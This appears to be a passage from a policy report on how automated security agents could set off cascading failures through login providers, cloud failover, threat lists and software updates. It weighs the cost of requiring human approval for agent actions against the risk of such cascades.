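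Cascades can happen often even if each action is very unlikely to start one. Scharre's CNAS report notes that the Patriot accidents happened in a war with 41,000 coalition flights, which gave a very unlikely error many opportunities to occur. If security agents took ten million actions a year and one in a million started a cascade, there would be ten cascades a year.

Sceptics are also right that slower defence has a definite cost, while that of cascades is conjectural. Suppose that requiring human approval for every action costs 1,000 companies an average of $20,000 a year in extra damage from intruders, or $20 million in total. If a large cascade would cost $2 billion, the rule pays for itself only if it lowers the yearly chance of one by at least one percentage point. Nobody can currently estimate the chance that precisely.

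The rule would cost less if people had to approve only actions that could affect outsiders. If these are one action in 20 and the cost falls in proportion, the rule costs $1 million a year and pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a cascade by 0.05 percentage points. The figures are invented, but they show why a narrow approval rule could be worthwhile even if large cascades are very unlikely.

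### Where the coupling is tightest

A security agent affects others through particular services, some of which meet the four conditions for a cascade more fully than the rest. The ratings below are judgements based on how the services work and on the earlier cases.

| Service | Shared medium? | Does one action become another's evidence? | Do responders push in the same direction? | Faster than people? |
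|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login providers | Yes | Yes, mass logouts can resemble an attack on accounts | Usually, by cancelling more sessions | Yes, seconds to minutes |
| Cloud failover | Yes, spare capacity | Yes, a surge can resemble a flood attack | Only if providers block instead of adding capacity | Yes, for customers able to move |
| Threat lists | Yes | Yes, by design | Usually, by adding more blocks | Sometimes; an hour to several months so far |
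| Automatic software updates | Yes | Rarely | Yes, by installing the same version | Often |

Login providers, which let staff use one account for many programs, are probably the most tightly coupled, because mass logouts add to the load that sets off more false alarms. But unlike unconnected companies, a provider can see the whole surge and limit how quickly people log in again. AWS had similar control over its failover in October 2025, but its engineers took hours to use it.

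Cloud failover most resembles the flash crash, but for now the coupling is looser than the payments example suggests. An application can move quickly to another cloud firm only if its owner keeps a current copy of the data there and has made the software work on both clouds. Signal was crippled for hours during the AWS outage, which suggests that even a major service may have no quick way to move. Cloud firms also want new customers, so they have a reason to add capacity when a surge looks legitimate. The risk will grow if recovery agents make moving easy, because more companies could then switch to the same backup provider within minutes.

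Threat lists meet the second condition most clearly, because they exist to turn one organisation's finding into evidence for others. Delay has been the main protection so far, but much of that delay could disappear if agents both publish verdicts and act on them automatically.

Automatic software updates are more likely to cause a common-cause failure than a chain reaction. Many programs include components from outside developers, and update tools can install new versions of them as soon as they appear. A faulty version could break thousands of systems, but one company's installation rarely triggers a reaction from another company's software. Waiting a few days before installing helps only if someone else installs sooner. If every company waits three days, the fault appears on the fourth, so companies would need to install at different times.

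These services can be more dangerous in combination. Suppose a threat list wrongly includes a login provider's address, and agents at hundreds of companies block it. The engineers who could lift the blocks may then be unable to log in to their own firewalls. AWS had a similar problem when many of its repair tools relied on the program that had failed. A company can prepare by keeping an emergency account that works without the login provider and regularly checking that its engineers can use it.
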